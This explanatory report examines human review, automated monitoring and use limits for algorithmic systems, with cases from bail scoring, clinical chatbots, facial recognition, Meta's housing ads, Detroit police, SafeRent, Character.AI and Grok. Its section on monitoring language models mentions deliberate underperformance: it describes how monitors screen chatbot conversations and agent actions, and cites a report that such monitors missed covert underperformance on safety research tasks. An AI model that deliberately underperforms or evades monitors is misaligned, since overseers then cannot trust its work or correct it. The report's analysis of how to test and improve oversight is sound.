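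The study is limited as evidence about human review in general because most of its analysis counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have shown without the fault. This tests whether staff can make up for missing data, but not whether they can correct a model that has learned the wrong patterns. If the model overestimated the risk for poor families because they appear more often in public records, the recalculated scores would have the same bias and the study would count them as correct.

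Reviewers can also introduce their own bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign of this in Allegheny, but cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which the gap in detention between Black and white defendants grew after judges began to see risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

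### Trials with judges and doctors

A randomised trial can show whether people decide better with an algorithm's advice than without it. In *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed early data from such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomised whether a judge saw a score called the Public Safety Assessment before ruling on an arrested person's release. Across nearly 1,900 cases, showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how the arrested people later behaved.

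*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael and colleagues' further analysis of the trial, found that the score did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The judge was therefore a useful safeguard against the algorithm, but it is unclear why the court needed the algorithm.

Doctors seem more easily swayed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six written cases. Half could consult correct advice from a chatbot, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% with the correct advice and 73.3% with the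 flawed advice, even though using the chatbot was optional and all the doctors could look things up elsewhere. The trial was small, and because it had no group without AI, it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Harmful advice gets past doctors in real hospitals too. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations (58%) ended up in the final clinical documentation.

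In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians use a chatbot that compared its assessment of a case with theirs and set out where the two disagreed. The clinicians scored 85% when the chatbot gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% when they used conventional resources. This is evidence that structured collaboration can improve diagnosis, but the study did not measure how often the clinicians would have caught a serious error by the chatbot.

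### Correcting an AI partway through a case

Most studies of review look at a single recommendation, but treating a patient involves a series of decisions, each of which can affect the next. Chen and colleagues tested whether correcting one mistake also makes later decisions safe. They gave seven AI systems information from 300 past cases, most involving heart patients, in the order that doctors could have known it. At each step, a system had to recommend tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. Another language model rated every decision, and people with clinical training checked a sample.

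Many systems made dangerous recommendations before reaching the right diagnosis. In the cases from a Chinese teaching hospital, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. In most of these failures, the system left out an urgent step or reached a conclusion too early. A reviewer who checked only the final diagnosis would have missed them.

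The researchers then restarted the system from the first error in a run. In some restarts, they told it only to reject its decision and reconsider. In others, they explained the problem, gave the right action and said why it was right. They compared the results on 150 errors that physicians had rated.

| Result | Told to reconsider | Given a full correction |
|---|---|---|
| System fixed the original error | 24.8% | 73.6% |
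| System recovered in a clinically defensible way | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New potentially unsafe decision within the next two steps | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A full correction worked far better overall, but new dangers followed it more often, possibly because a system that changes its plan has more new decisions to get wrong than one that ignores the feedback and mostly continues as before. A doctor who corrected an AI's drug choice would therefore need to check the dose and the discharge plan that followed, even if the AI had accepted the correction.

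The full corrections also assume that the reviewer has already found the error and knows the right answer, which is often the hardest part of reviewing. The study used stored records, so no patient received the treatment and the harm was only potential.

### Does review only move the blame?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies make it easier to justify using flawed algorithms and shift responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause from the agencies and developers to the staff who use them.

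At a Sainsbury's in London, staff told Warren Rajah to leave and took away his shopping after a facial recognition alert about someone else, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026). Sainsbury's said this was "not an issue with the facial recognition technology in use", and Facewatch, which supplies the system, blamed human error. At a B&M store in Cardiff, staff told Byron Long he was barred for stealing £75 of goods on an earlier visit. Security footage showed he had paid for the one thing he took, a £7 packet of cat treats. Facewatch again blamed human error.

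The companies may be right about where each mistake happened. Staff seem to have confused Rajah with the man in the alert, and somebody wrongly recorded Long as a thief. Better face-matching software might not have helped either man. But the shops chose a system in which an employee has to recognise a stranger from a phone screen and confront them. Blaming the employee gives the shop and its supplier less reason to change the alerts, the watchlist or the training.

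Human review can reduce risk, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. Hotline staff in Allegheny investigated many high-risk cases that the tool had scored too low, whereas full automation would have relied on the faulty scores. Green accepts that people should sometimes be involved. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to show that using one is appropriate and that research supports the kind of oversight it plans. The agency would therefore have to show that its reviewers can catch the algorithm's errors. The public could then review this justification and accept or reject it.

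An agency can measure this by mixing cases with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary work. A police force could search for volunteers who are not in its database and count how many lookalikes its operators accept, then search for volunteers whose photos it has added and count how many correct matches the operators reject. These counts estimate c and w, which the force could calculate separately for each ethnic group. It would need to prevent anyone from acting on the test matches, and to run enough tests that operators could not easily tell them from real searches. If operators accepted most of the lookalikes, the force would have to treat the software's false positive rate as roughly the rate at which innocent people come under suspicion.

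## What can automated monitoring detect, and what should follow an alarm?

A reviewer who checks one case at a time may not notice that a system's errors are becoming more common. Automated monitoring can help because it calculates the same figures every day or week and raises an alarm when one moves too far. O'Neil compares it to a plane's cockpit, where pilots need dials to warn them of danger even though engineers tested the plane before it flew. For an algorithm, each dial tracks a failure that an audit has identified and has a "redline", such as the largest acceptable gap in average outcomes between groups.

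### Inputs, outputs, errors and harms

A hospital can monitor a system's input data, its scores, its errors or the harm that follows. Input data and scores are available immediately. Errors and harm matter more but take longer to appear.

| Monitored quantity | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of X-rays from a new machine | A change in what the same inputs mean |
| Outputs | Share of patients flagged each week | The wrong patients flagged in the usual numbers |
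| Errors | Share of fractures missed | A badly chosen target, and errors that nobody follows up |
| Harms | Delayed operations, complaints, wrongful arrests | People who never learn that an algorithm affected them |

Input monitoring is good at finding broken data. In Allegheny County, comparing the share of zeros in families' records with the share in the training data might have revealed the child welfare tool's fault without waiting to see what happened to the children.

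Output monitoring is just as fast but harder to interpret. A rise in sepsis alerts could mean that the model has gone wrong or that more patients have infections. Similarly, the UK police's count of potential matches could not show how many of the matches lost at the higher threshold were correct.

Monitoring a model's prediction errors does not reveal that it was built to predict the wrong target. The cost algorithm predicted costs well, so a chart of its errors would have looked fine year after year. Complaints would not have revealed the problem either, because patients do not complain about being left out of a care programme they have never heard of.

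### Measuring drift

Drift can mean that the mix of cases has changed, or that the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. If x is the data on a case and y its true outcome, the first is a change in P(x) and the second a change in P(y | x). Monitoring only the inputs can detect the first kind of drift but not the second.

A simple way to measure a change in the mix is to compare the share of cases in each category before and after:

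D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the old share of category i and qᵢ the new one. Suppose 50% of the patients in a model's training data were under 65, 30% were 65 to 79 and 20% were 80 or older. This month the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%. The differences are 15, 0 and 15 points, and D is half their sum, or 15%. This is the share of patients who would have to move to another age band for the two mixes to match.

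That change is harmless if the model works equally well at every age, so an alarm on inputs is a reason to look for errors but does not prove there are any. Errors can also occur without an alarm. If the hospital adopts a drug that halves the risk of illness among patients with certain test results, D may stay at zero while the model overestimates every one of those patients' risk.

### When true outcomes arrive late or never

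A hospital may need months of scans and surgical records to learn which hips were broken, and a lender may wait years to see who defaults. The Allegheny tool's predictions cover two years, so monitoring its errors would always show how the system performed two years ago.

Some outcomes are never observed. A lender that refuses an applicant does not find out whether that person would have repaid. A welfare office that investigates only flagged applications can count its false positives but not its false negatives. A patient sent home with a missed fracture may go to a different hospital, so the first hospital may not learn of the error. Liu and colleagues warn that hospitals often do not routinely collect the truth about each case, and suggest using weaker evidence, such as registers of adverse events and feedback from users, as long as the auditors state its limits. The main limit is that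 both sources record only errors that somebody noticed.

A better remedy is to check a random sample of the cases the system did not flag, though this takes a lot of work when the condition is rare. If 2% of patients are ill and the model catches 90% of them, staff would have to test about 400 to 500 unflagged patients to expect to find one missed case. Even a complete record of outcomes can mislead if doctors acted on the alerts and prevented some of the illness the model predicted.

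### Adding up small changes

Error rates vary from week to week by chance. An alarm that sounds only after one terrible week will miss a small rise that lasts for months, and an alarm set low enough to catch the small rise will sound constantly. A cumulative-sum chart gets around this by adding up the excess over several weeks:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − p0 − k)

In this formula, x(t) is the error rate in week t, p0 is the normal rate, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero, rises in bad weeks and falls in good ones, but never below zero, so a long good spell cannot cancel out a later problem. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h.

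Suppose a system normally gets 5% of cases wrong, and the hospital sets k at 1 percentage point and h at 5. Each week the chart adds the error rate and subtracts 6.

| Week | Error rate (%) | Change before the floor at zero | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | +2 | 5 |
| 7 | 8 | +2 | 7 (alarm) |

The chart raised an alarm in the fourth week of the rise. No single week exceeded 10%, so a rule with that weekly threshold would not have raised one.

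The usual choice for k is half the increase that the hospital wants to catch. Here that increase is from 5% to 7%, so k is 1. A higher h means fewer false alarms but slower detection. If the error rate settles at exactly 8%, S grows by 2 a week and passes an h of 5 in the third week. It would take five weeks to pass an h of 8.

The right limit also depends on the number of cases. With 50 cases a week, this chart would give a false alarm about every 15 weeks on average even if the true error rate stayed at 5%, because three extra errors in a week raise the rate by six points. With 200 cases a week, false alarms would come roughly once in five years. If a small clinic copied a large hospital's settings, it would get so many false alarms that staff would soon stop trusting the chart.

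### How many true cases a monitor needs

Sensitivity is the hardest figure to monitor, because only people who really have the condition count towards it. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its model's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The standard approximation for the number of true cases is

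n = [(1.645√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842√(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The numerator is 0.494 + 0.337, or 0.83. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 69 true cases. Finding those cases requires far more patients.

| Group | Patients needed at 2% prevalence | Time at 500 patients a week |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3,450 | 7 weeks |
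| A subgroup that makes up 5% of patients | 69,000 in the whole hospital | 138 weeks |

A model whose sensitivity had dropped from 90% to 80% in the subgroup could therefore run for more than two and a half years before the hospital had enough cases for a fair test. By then it would have missed about 14 of the 69 ill patients, instead of the seven expected at 90% sensitivity. Detecting a smaller drop, from 90% to 85%, would require about 250 true cases, nearly four times as many.

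Twenty hospitals of the same size could reach 69 cases in seven weeks by pooling their records. Pooling would help detect a fault in the model itself, such as poor performance on deformed hips, but the other hospitals' good results could hide a local fault, such as the hip detector's unsuitable threshold at Stanford. A hospital can also monitor each subgroup's inputs and scores, which accumulate much faster than confirmed illnesses. If either changes, doctors can review a sample of cases.

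### False alarms and the people who receive them

An organisation that monitors carefully may run so many charts that most of its alarms are false, even if each chart rarely gives a false alarm. A hospital with 20 models and ten charts for each would have 200 charts. If each chart gave a false alarm once every five years, the hospital would get 40 false alarms a year. If five models also failed that year and the charts caught four of them, only four of the 44 alarms (9%) would be genuine, a smaller share than for the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan.

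The hospital could cut the number of charts by keeping only those that correspond to the worst failures in its audit and reviewing the rest every few months. It could also require two kinds of evidence, such as a change in the inputs and a rise in errors, before alerting a senior doctor.

An alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it. A nurse can stop trusting a sepsis score but cannot switch off the model, and the developer who can repair it may not know that a ward changed its blood tests last week. Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share what they find, including errors that staff caught before anyone came to harm, because another hospital with the same system may not have the same safeguards. They note that the professional body for radiologists in Australia and New Zealand recommends that each imaging department name a radiologist to audit its algorithms regularly,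 but they add that few doctors have the right training.

Many hospitals have not done even basic checks on their predictive models. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey had such models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested it for bias. A hospital could answer yes after testing a model once, so the share that monitored its models continuously was probably lower. These shares may have risen since the survey.

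### Deciding on the response in advance

The slides in *Algorithm Audits* distinguish between a warning, which prompts someone to investigate, and an intervention, which changes what the system does. The evidence required for each should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Weak evidence is enough to start an investigation, since an unnecessary one wastes a few hours, but a shutdown needs stronger evidence because it takes the system away from every patient it would have helped.

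A hospital with a hip-fracture detector might agree on a plan like this one, which is invented.

| Trigger | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The chart of flagged films passes its limit | Investigate: read 50 recent films within two days | Lead radiologist |
| Errors rise soon after a software update | Roll back to the previous version | Head of imaging systems |
| The detector catches fewer than 85 of the last 100 fractures | Hard stop: switch it off, and have doctors read films unaided | Clinical director |

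Rolling back to the old version is quick if that version is still available, as it was when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o's replies too flattering. Rolling back works when the update caused the fault. If the patients or the X-ray machines have changed instead, the old version will probably do as badly as the new one.

The hard stop applies when the detector catches fewer than 85 of 100 fractures. If its true sensitivity is still 90%, the chance of this happening in any given 100 is about 4%. If its sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the chance is about 87%. The rule is therefore reasonably reliable, but at the fracture rate in Adelaide's emergency X-rays, it would take about 700 X-rays to accumulate 100 fractures. A sudden, total failure needs a faster trigger, such as a day with no fractures flagged.

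Liu and colleagues recommend that everyone with a stake in the system agree on hard-stop thresholds, and that these reflect values such as equity as well as overall accuracy. A hospital could therefore set a separate minimum for older patients, if it has enough of them to measure. Agreeing on the action in advance also makes the decision to stop simpler, because without a plan it often falls to the people who chose the system and have come to rely on it.

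Ideally, the minimum would be the point at which doctors do better without the system. Few hospitals can calculate it, because they seldom measure how accurate their doctors are at a given task. Liu and colleagues mention the UK's screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease as exceptions.

### Meta's housing ads

Meta's settlement with the US government is an example of a monitor correcting a system automatically while an outsider checks the results. An official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development filed the complaint that led to it in August 2018, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*. The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022, challenging three practices that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta had let advertisers include or exclude people by traits such as race and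 sex. It offered a tool that relied partly on those traits to find users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience. Its own algorithms also used those traits to decide which people in the chosen audience saw a housing ad.

The third practice is the hardest for anyone outside the company to notice. Even if a landlord chooses an audience that is half men and half women, the algorithm might show the ad mostly to men because it predicts they are more likely to click.

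Meta settled the same day. It denied any wrongdoing, according to Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022). It paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. It also stopped using the lookalike tool for housing ads and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

#### How the system works

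*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The system first identifies an ad's eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. It then calculates each group's share of all ad views in that audience and its share of the views of this particular ad, and compares the two shares using the same formula as the measure of drift above. Meta calls the result the variance, although it is not variance in the statistical sense.

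If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but men receive 40% of the ad's views and women 60%, the variance is ½(10 + 10), or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's views from women to men to match the eligible audience. Meta calculates the variance for race in the same way, using four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but does not hold data on their race. Writing for the company in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) explains that it estimates race from surnames and postal areas, using census statistics. It adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

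The correction happens in the auction that decides which ad a user sees. Each ad competes on

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

where the estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The system multiplies the bid by a number that can be above or below one. Suppose an ad has a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 0.12, and it loses to a rival at 0.13. With a multiplier of 1.2, its value rises to 0.14 and it wins. A machine learning model decides whether to adjust each bid up or down from the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, without being given the user's race or sex. The system then measures the audience again and continues throughout the campaign.

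#### Targets and results

The parties agreed on numerical targets in January 2023. Each sets the minimum share of housing ads that must have a variance within 5% or 10%. The targets took effect in stages, the last by the end of that year, according to the Justice Department. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024. Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed as the outside reviewer and the government accepted.

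| Variance | Target, ads with at least 300 views | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, though about one in six ads with at least 300 views still had a variance by race above 10%.

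Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's to the first decimal place in every row, but this is only limited reassurance because Guidehouse applied the same formula to totals that Meta supplied. It also tested the method on synthetic data and found that the results were sensitive to how Meta estimates race. But Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse, which Meta pays, had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

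Meta also monitors the monitoring system itself. The system normally requests a sample of 6,000 users to measure an eligible audience. An alert goes off if more than 1% of requests in 24 hours return less than three quarters of the expected sample. Guidehouse found that some samples were too small, but there were too few of these to change whether Meta had met its targets.

#### An independent test

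Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran pairs of identical ads and declared only one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turns the system on. Advertisers must declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things, such as a hair product, golf and college courses. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

Without the system, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure race. With it, the variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers could not see the true eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that had the system on, which made those ads likely to score well. The test is good evidence that the system made different ads' audiences more alike, but weaker evidence that those audiences matched the eligible audience, which Meta was meant to match.

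With the system on, ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. Meta would otherwise have shown the hair product ad mostly to Black users and women. In four of six comparisons, the system reduced the ad's reach in both groups compared, so equality came from reducing everyone's access. This loss was avoidable, because Imana and colleagues reached more people in every group, at a lower cost than Meta's system, by splitting an ad's budget instead.

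None of this would have breached the settlement, because its targets cover only the balance of views. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero if the eligible audience is evenly split. The targets also count every ad equally. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers do not show that Meta has done this. They recommend separate targets for small and large ads and a measure based on people instead of views.

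#### After the settlement

The agreement ran until 27 June 2026, according to a joint letter the Justice Department sent to the court. It is unclear whether the parties extended it, or whether Meta has kept the system running since, and if so at what level. Austin promised in 2023 that the company would keep improving the technology, but named no targets for the period after the settlement.

In October 2023, Meta voluntarily extended the system to US ads for jobs and credit, which gives some idea of what may happen without binding targets. Imana and colleagues ran their hair product ad under each label.

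| Label on the ad | Share of views by Black users |
|---|---|
| None, system off | 60–65% |
| Jobs or credit, system on voluntarily | 55–60% |
| Housing, system on under the settlement | 43–44% |

Under the voluntary labels, the variance stayed above 10%. The test was small, with one ad shown to three audiences under each label. Still, the same company had a system that could reduce the variance much further, and it did so where a court could enforce the result.

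### Monitoring language models

A chatbot's errors are harder to count than an ad's audience, because most prompts have no single correct reply. Developers use other models to check conversations for particular problems, such as a user in danger or a request for help with a crime. A small, cheap classifier can screen every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a larger model, which passes the worst to a person. This limits how many private conversations staff have to read.

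Serious problems are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of ten million conversations a day are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would flag 99 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

| Stage | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are genuine |
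|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| After a larger model re-reads the flags | 89 | 100 | 47% |

The second stage removes enough false alarms to make human review possible, but it also misses another ten dangerous conversations. It would remove fewer false alarms if the two models tended to make the same mistakes.

Some language models work as agents, which run commands, edit files or send messages on a user's behalf. A monitor can read each action, and sometimes the reasoning the agent wrote beforehand. Timing matters more for agents than for conversations. Reviewing the record afterwards can help someone undo an edit to a file, but not a payment or a published password, so a monitor has to check those actions before they happen. Checking every action in advance causes delays and false alarms. If a monitor wrongly stops one harmless action in a thousand, an agent that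 takes 200 actions has an 18% chance of at least one needless interruption. A company might therefore require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse and review the rest later.

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that such monitors can miss failures. Reading a random sample of the conversations that a monitor passed will rarely show how many failures it misses. In the example above, about 11 dangerous conversations get through each day among ten million, so someone who read 1,000 of the passed conversations would almost certainly find none. Developers can learn more by planting conversations and actions with known faults and counting how many the monitor catches, although this tests only for the kinds of failure they have already thought of.

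## When is it enough to limit where, by whom and on whom a system is used?

Monitoring may show that a system fails only in some cases, or does serious harm only in some uses. The organisation can then stop using the system for those and keep it for the rest. This is quick because nobody has to retrain a model, and everyone else still benefits. The limit is enough only if somebody can recognise the excluded cases beforehand and it binds the people who would like to ignore it. The excluded people also need an alternative that is no worse than the system.

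### Kinds of limit and how they fail

| What the limit restricts | Example | How people evade or forget it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Police may search for faces only in violent crimes | An officer records a minor crime as a serious one |
| Users | Only trained examiners may run searches | Staff share a login or ask another agency to search |
| Subjects or inputs | A fracture detector sets aside hips with implants | Nobody recognises the excluded case |
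| Place and time | Cameras scan one street for one day | A trial becomes permanent |
| Features | A chatbot cannot edit photos | Another app still offers the feature |
| Volume | An account can send 100 prompts an hour | One person opens many accounts |
| Autonomy | An agent needs approval to make a payment | The user approves every request unread |

An organisation can enforce most of these limits through a technical block, a contract, an internal policy or a law. A technical block works even when staff have forgotten why it exists, but it stops only what the software can recognise, and only on the route into the system where it is installed. A contract can bind a developer's customers, but the developer may never see how they use the system. People harmed by the system usually have no right to enforce the contract.

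An internal policy can cover judgments that software cannot make, such as whether a suspicion is reasonable, but it depends on staff knowing the rule and managers punishing breaches. A law also binds organisations that never agreed to the limit, but someone has to discover the breach and bring a case.

Unlike other limits on use, volume limits reduce total damage without making any single use safer. An account limited to 100 prompts an hour instead of 1,000 can do at most a tenth of the damage in that time.

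### Limits on general-purpose AI models

The developer of a large language model cannot foresee everything its users will try, whereas a hospital can list the uses of a fracture detector. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes that developers prepare limits before releasing a model and apply them if it turns out to be dangerous. These would restrict particular users, how often people could use the model, its features and its uses, with shutdown as the last resort.

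A developer could combine these limits. In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of prompts users can send, which makes autonomous agents practical, and some users set those agents to destabilise a government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. Shutting down the model would also have stopped the attackers, but it would have cut off services that had come to depend on it.

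O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that developers may struggle to identify people who use a model through another company's app. They also considered the limits largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls access. Some feature limits are also weaker than they look. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it less likely to answer them but does not remove its ability to do so.

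AI companies have since adopted several of these measures. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That September it barred companies from using its models if they were majority-owned by firms from China or other countries where it does not offer them, even if the companies operated elsewhere. The same month OpenAI began letting parents block ChatGPT at certain hours or turn off features such as image generation. In February 2026 it began giving users fuller access to its models' cybersecurity abilities if they verified their identity.

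### Detroit's rules on arrests and line-ups

Detroit police used facial recognition software to search for a man who had stolen from a shop in 2018, and it wrongly suggested Robert Williams. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news organisation, police then showed six photos to a shop employee who had watched the security video but had not been present at the theft. The employee picked Williams, and police arrested him. The city later paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

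The line-up added little evidence, although it seemed to confirm the match. A wrong match is usually a lookalike, so a witness who compares the line-up photos with the picture used for the match is likely to choose that person too. A witness guessing at random among six photos would pick an innocent suspect one time in six, and a lookalike is more likely than that to be picked.

In 2019, Detroit's police oversight board barred arrests based only on a facial recognition match. The rule still allowed an arrest based on a match and a line-up. In February 2023, police misidentified Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was not. Warnings have also failed elsewhere. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, wrote that in most known wrongful arrests of this kind, police had been warned about relying on the match.

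Williams's settlement set stricter rules for each stage. It is attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search | Still images only, and only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or the most serious kind of home break-in |
| Match | Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off before it becomes a lead |
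| Line-up | A supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect |
| Arrest | Police need independent evidence beyond the match and the line-up, and written approval from two commanders |

Only someone who saw the suspect in person can view a line-up. The officer who runs it must not know which person is the suspect and must show the photos one at a time. None of the photos may come from the face search. Under these rules, police could not have run a face search for the thief in Williams's case, because shoplifting does not qualify. The employee also could not have served as a witness.

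An officer who breaks the facial recognition rules faces dismissal. The department also agreed not to weaken the new protections for four years, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. After that, the limit will depend on the department and its oversight board.

The Detroit Police Department ran 28 facial recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 total was 91% lower than the 2023 total, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) shows that only one of the nine searches produced a lead, that all nine pictures were of Black men, and that the department recorded no breaches of its policy. In 2020, 60% of 115 requests led to a possible match.

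Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, so the limit has probably reduced that risk. It is harder to tell whether the limit made the remaining arrests safer. The department told BridgeDetroit it had no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. It had completed the audit of old cases that the settlement required, but could not immediately supply a summary. The count of breaches also comes from the department itself.

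Detroit police can ask the state police to run searches on their behalf. The department says its reports include those searches. When BridgeDetroit tried to check this with the state police, the agency said producing the records would cost $1,000.

### SafeRent and tenants with housing vouchers

SafeRent Solutions sells American landlords a three-digit score for rental applicants. According to the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent uses criteria set by the landlord to report whether to approve the applicant, approve with conditions or decline. Mary Louis and other applicants sued, claiming that the score was disproportionately low for Black and Hispanic people whose public housing vouchers would pay most of their rent. This account of the claim comes from *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*, by NCLC, a consumer law organisation that helped represent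 them.

SafeRent denied wrongdoing. It argued that it was not responsible for discrimination because landlords made the final decision, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The judge let the main claims proceed, and the company settled for about $2.3 million.

For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords scores, or recommendations based on scores, for applicants with vouchers. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the applicants, says this applies nationwide and that landlords must now assess these applicants on their whole record. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) quotes a clause under which a landlord who requests a score must certify that the applicant does not currently hold a voucher. The company's "affordable" scoring model may not show a score for anyone.

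The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) lets the court enforce the agreement for five years after SafeRent confirms the changes. According to Greater Boston Legal Services (2024), which represented the applicants, an independent organisation acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new tenant score that SafeRent develops and wants to use after the five years.

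The limit combines a contract, a block on the report and a court's power to enforce both, but a landlord who wrongly certifies that an applicant has no voucher can still get a score. The settlement also does not bind SafeRent's competitors. Landlords still see the applicant's record, so one who rejects people for old debts can keep doing so without a score. It is unclear whether landlords have accepted more tenants with vouchers since the change.

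Information that identifies people for protection can also be used to discriminate against them. A landlord who has to ask about vouchers to complete the certification may reject everyone who has one. In July 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) announced a settlement with Tenant Turner, a platform for booking visits to rental homes. Tenant Turner removed functions that could identify applicants with vouchers or keep them from booking a visit.

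### Character.AI and under-18s

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Parents sued the company after the suicides of teenagers who had spent long periods talking to its chatbots. On 29 October 2025, it announced that by 25 November it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

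The company excluded teenagers from one feature instead of trying to make every conversation safe for them. This was reasonable because long conversations are hard to check and the harm may build up over weeks. But the limit works only on teenagers whom the company recognises as teenagers. It said it would identify them with its own age-estimation model and outside age-checking services.

An age check misses some minors and flags some adults as minors. Suppose a service has ten million users, one million of them under 18, and its age model catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

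| Users | Blocked from chat | Still able to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 450,000 | 8,550,000 |

A third of the blocked users are adults, so the company needs a way for them to prove their age, such as an identity document or a selfie. Those checks raise privacy concerns, and some teenagers will pass them with a parent's document. The 100,000 minors the model missed can keep chatting without having to evade it. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also block more adults.

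Teenagers can also move to another service, so the number who stopped using Character.AI for open-ended chat because of its limit may be larger than the number who stopped using companion chatbots altogether.

### Grok's image editing

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users asked it to edit photos of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. X often displayed the results publicly beneath the original post, where the person in the photo could see them.

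xAI made its first change on 9 January, when Grok's account on X began to refuse image requests from people who did not pay for a subscription. This limited who could use the feature, although the harm came from what the feature did. It left paying users free to make the same images, and people could still edit photos for free elsewhere, including in the separate Grok app. Payment details might help police identify an abuser afterwards, but they do nothing to prevent the first image.

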